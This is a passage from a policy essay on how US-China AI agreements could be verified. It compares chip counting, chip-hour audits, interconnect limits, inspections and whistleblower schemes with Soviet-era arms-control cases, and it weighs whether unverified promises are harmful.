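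A shorter project is also easier to keep secret. A project with a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year has a 66 per cent chance of going undiscovered for four years, but a 97 per cent chance of going undiscovered for three months. Better chips and algorithms therefore help a cheat both by shrinking the site and by shortening the time in which somebody might talk. Negotiators could lower the limit as the technology improved, but it would then cover many more ordinary users.

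A state could obtain a forbidden model without a large training run, for example by stealing another country's weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that agreements may eventually have to cover the later stages of training and the use of finished models.

### Undeclared sites

Satellites and power records work best for detecting large projects that nobody has tried to disguise. Wasil and colleagues list obvious countermeasures, such as building underground, pumping waste heat into a lake and putting the data centre inside a power station.

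For reasons like these, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips at the factory or in declared data centres, then install cameras to check that none left. American inspectors at Votkinsk did a similar job for missiles.

Tracking chips depends on an accurate first count. A government that hid chips before the inspectors arrived would have a secret stock even if every later record were correct. Tracking also becomes harder as more countries learn to make their own chips. Bessent says China is trying to do so and is probably many years behind. American export limits make counting easier for now by keeping advanced chips in fewer countries, but they also give China more reason to build factories that a future agreement would have to cover.

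Chips might also report where they are. A chip would answer signals from several servers, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. A government that extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem.

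### Dual-use cover

If a data centre is declared, inspectors still need to find out what its chips are doing. In chip accounting, the operator keeps a record of every task, and inspectors check whether the unexplained chip-hours could add up to a forbidden run. They could also rerun parts of a recorded task on computers that both sides trust and compare the results.

The accounts would have to be nearly complete. The run in the example needs about 350 million chip-hours. A country with a million H100s has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so the run would use only 4 per cent of them. An audit that accounted for 95 per cent of the country's chip-hours would leave enough unaccounted for to hide the whole run.

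Limits on the connections between chips may be easier to check. Chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, but a model answering questions in text can run on a small group of chips that sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The missile sensor developed for the INF Treaty worked on the same principle.

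Baker and colleagues describe more demanding methods. Devices that both sides had examined could intercept the data passing between chips, or measure the chips' power use, and compare the results with the declared work. The chips could also keep secure logs. These methods could show much more than a visitor would see, but a government that owns the building has years to look for ways to make the results misleading.

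### Managed visits

Soviet hosts limited what foreigners could see at Shikhany and Obolensk. A host has fewer opportunities to do this when the inspectors' task is simple. An inspector counting chips, for example, does not have to interpret a scientist's explanation and can return with a camera.

A host could more easily stage a visit to test a model, because it could present a weaker model than the one it uses. Inspectors would have to establish that the model they test has the same weights and code as the one in use. One proposal relies on a sealed area of the chip that runs only programs both sides have approved, so that inspectors can test the model without copying it. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions fairly soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a government.

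### Uninformed spokesmen

Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower schemes among the checks that need the least preparation, but they say the results depend on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they can lie.

At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees knew that the work was offensive. If inspectors had interviewed 50 employees chosen at random, they would have had a 30 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knew, and that person could have lied. The others would have sincerely denied that the programme existed. Inspectors of AI projects would do better to choose people who handle purchasing, electricity or chip allocation, and to compare their answers on small points of fact.

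AI engineers might be harder to keep ignorant than Soviet workers were. Most people working on a very large training run would realise they were training a model, although they might not know its full size or that it broke an agreement. But if AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

Whistleblowers also need a safe way to speak. Pasechnik waited until he was abroad, and Mirzayanov, who spoke out in Moscow, went to prison. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person, since a government could block its employees' access to a telephone line or website. The officials who answer the US-China incident channel will need similar access to people at the companies, or they may unknowingly pass on false assurances, as Ambassador Dobrynin did.

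### What is ready

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. A year later, Baker and colleagues still thought governments could probably get around the methods based on chips and attached devices.

| Check | State of readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, customs and financial records, spying | In use for other purposes | Small or disguised sites |
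| Counting chips in declared data centres | Possible now | Governments have to let inspectors in |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Nearly ready | Protecting people in a closed country |
| Limits on links between chips | Proposed; needs only minor changes to existing equipment | Inspectors need access and continuous monitoring |
| Devices that tap data or measure power | Proposed | Nobody has proved them against a determined government |
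| Secure reporting by the chips themselves | Some features are already on sale; treaty use is only proposed | Chips in the hands of a government that wants to tamper with them |
| A trusted AI system as inspector, like the one Trump proposed for biological weapons | Proposed | Both sides would have to trust it |

The checks that governments could begin soonest are those already used in Cold War arms control, which require consent more than new technology. They would be reasonably good at finding a large undeclared data centre but much worse at showing what a declared one was doing.

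### Are unverified promises worse than none?

One policy conclusion from the Soviet cases is that states should make no promises about AI until they can verify that the promises are being kept. A state that keeps an unverified promise gives up something that a cheat keeps. The United States lost little this way under the Biological Weapons Convention because it had already decided that it did not need germ weapons. A government that stopped training its best AI models would give up something it values highly, and a rival that continued in secret could gain a real advantage. The government's own public might also press it to spend less on intelligence because the problem seemed solved.

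The Soviet cases are a strong argument against an unverified limit on AI development. They are a much weaker argument against the present US-China commitments, because neither country has agreed to slow down. The commitments would become dangerous if either government treated them as evidence of the other's restraint and so held back its own work or relaxed its monitoring.

The Soviet cases can also support the opposite conclusion, that weak measures prepare the way for inspection. In Europe, the Stockholm inspections and the much stricter INF Treaty followed the Helsinki promise to announce manoeuvres. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the AI dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. He also thought the September summit might have achieved close to the most that relations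 between the two countries allowed.

The declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to make in 1986 have not led to inspections in forty years. The military talks progressed because Gorbachev wanted an agreement and overruled his generals. No comparable change is visible in Washington or Beijing. According to VOA, Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

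Early talks can still be useful if they prepare for a moment when leaders want more. The SALT commission did this when it settled how each side should dismantle launchers. The two governments could use the AI dialogue to define an incident and agree to answer questions within a fixed time, as the states at Stockholm did with their 24-hour rule. Each could also let the other's experts count the chips in one of its data centres. The trial would reveal little, but it would show which procedures cause trouble before either side had to rely on them.

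For now, states should probably accept and keep working on promises that require them to give up little, while treating those promises as little evidence of intent. They should refuse to give up more without verification to match. They could agree fairly early to limit the number of chips at registered sites. A promise not to train a certain kind of model should wait until inspectors have some way to see what the chips are doing.

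### A race against an imagined lead

Governments can also mistakenly believe in a secret programme that does not exist. The United States built missiles in the early 1960s partly because it believed in a Soviet lead that Khrushchev had invented. In AI, the release of an impressive model could have the same effect as Sputnik. It would prove that a country's engineers had reached a certain level, but not how many chips they had or what they were keeping back, and a worried rival might overestimate both.

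Officials already cite the competition as a reason to move quickly. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists in Washington have opposed strict safety rules, arguing that they would hand the American advantage to China. If either government came to believe the other had a large hidden project, it would have a strong reason to cut short its own safety tests.

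Chip counts could help countries avoid overestimating a rival's AI program, as well as catch cheating. If records from factories and power companies showed that a country had only 200,000 advanced chips, its rival could rule out a secret project that needed a million, much as photographs from Corona satellites helped the United States rule out a large Soviet missile force in 1961.

A country with fewer chips than its rival may want to hide the gap if its government decides, as Khrushchev did, that a false reputation for strength protects it better than an accurate count. The stronger side could make a count easier to accept by offering something in return, such as more chips for data centres that inspectors can visit. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar trade, in which checks on how buyers use exported chips would replace some current bans.
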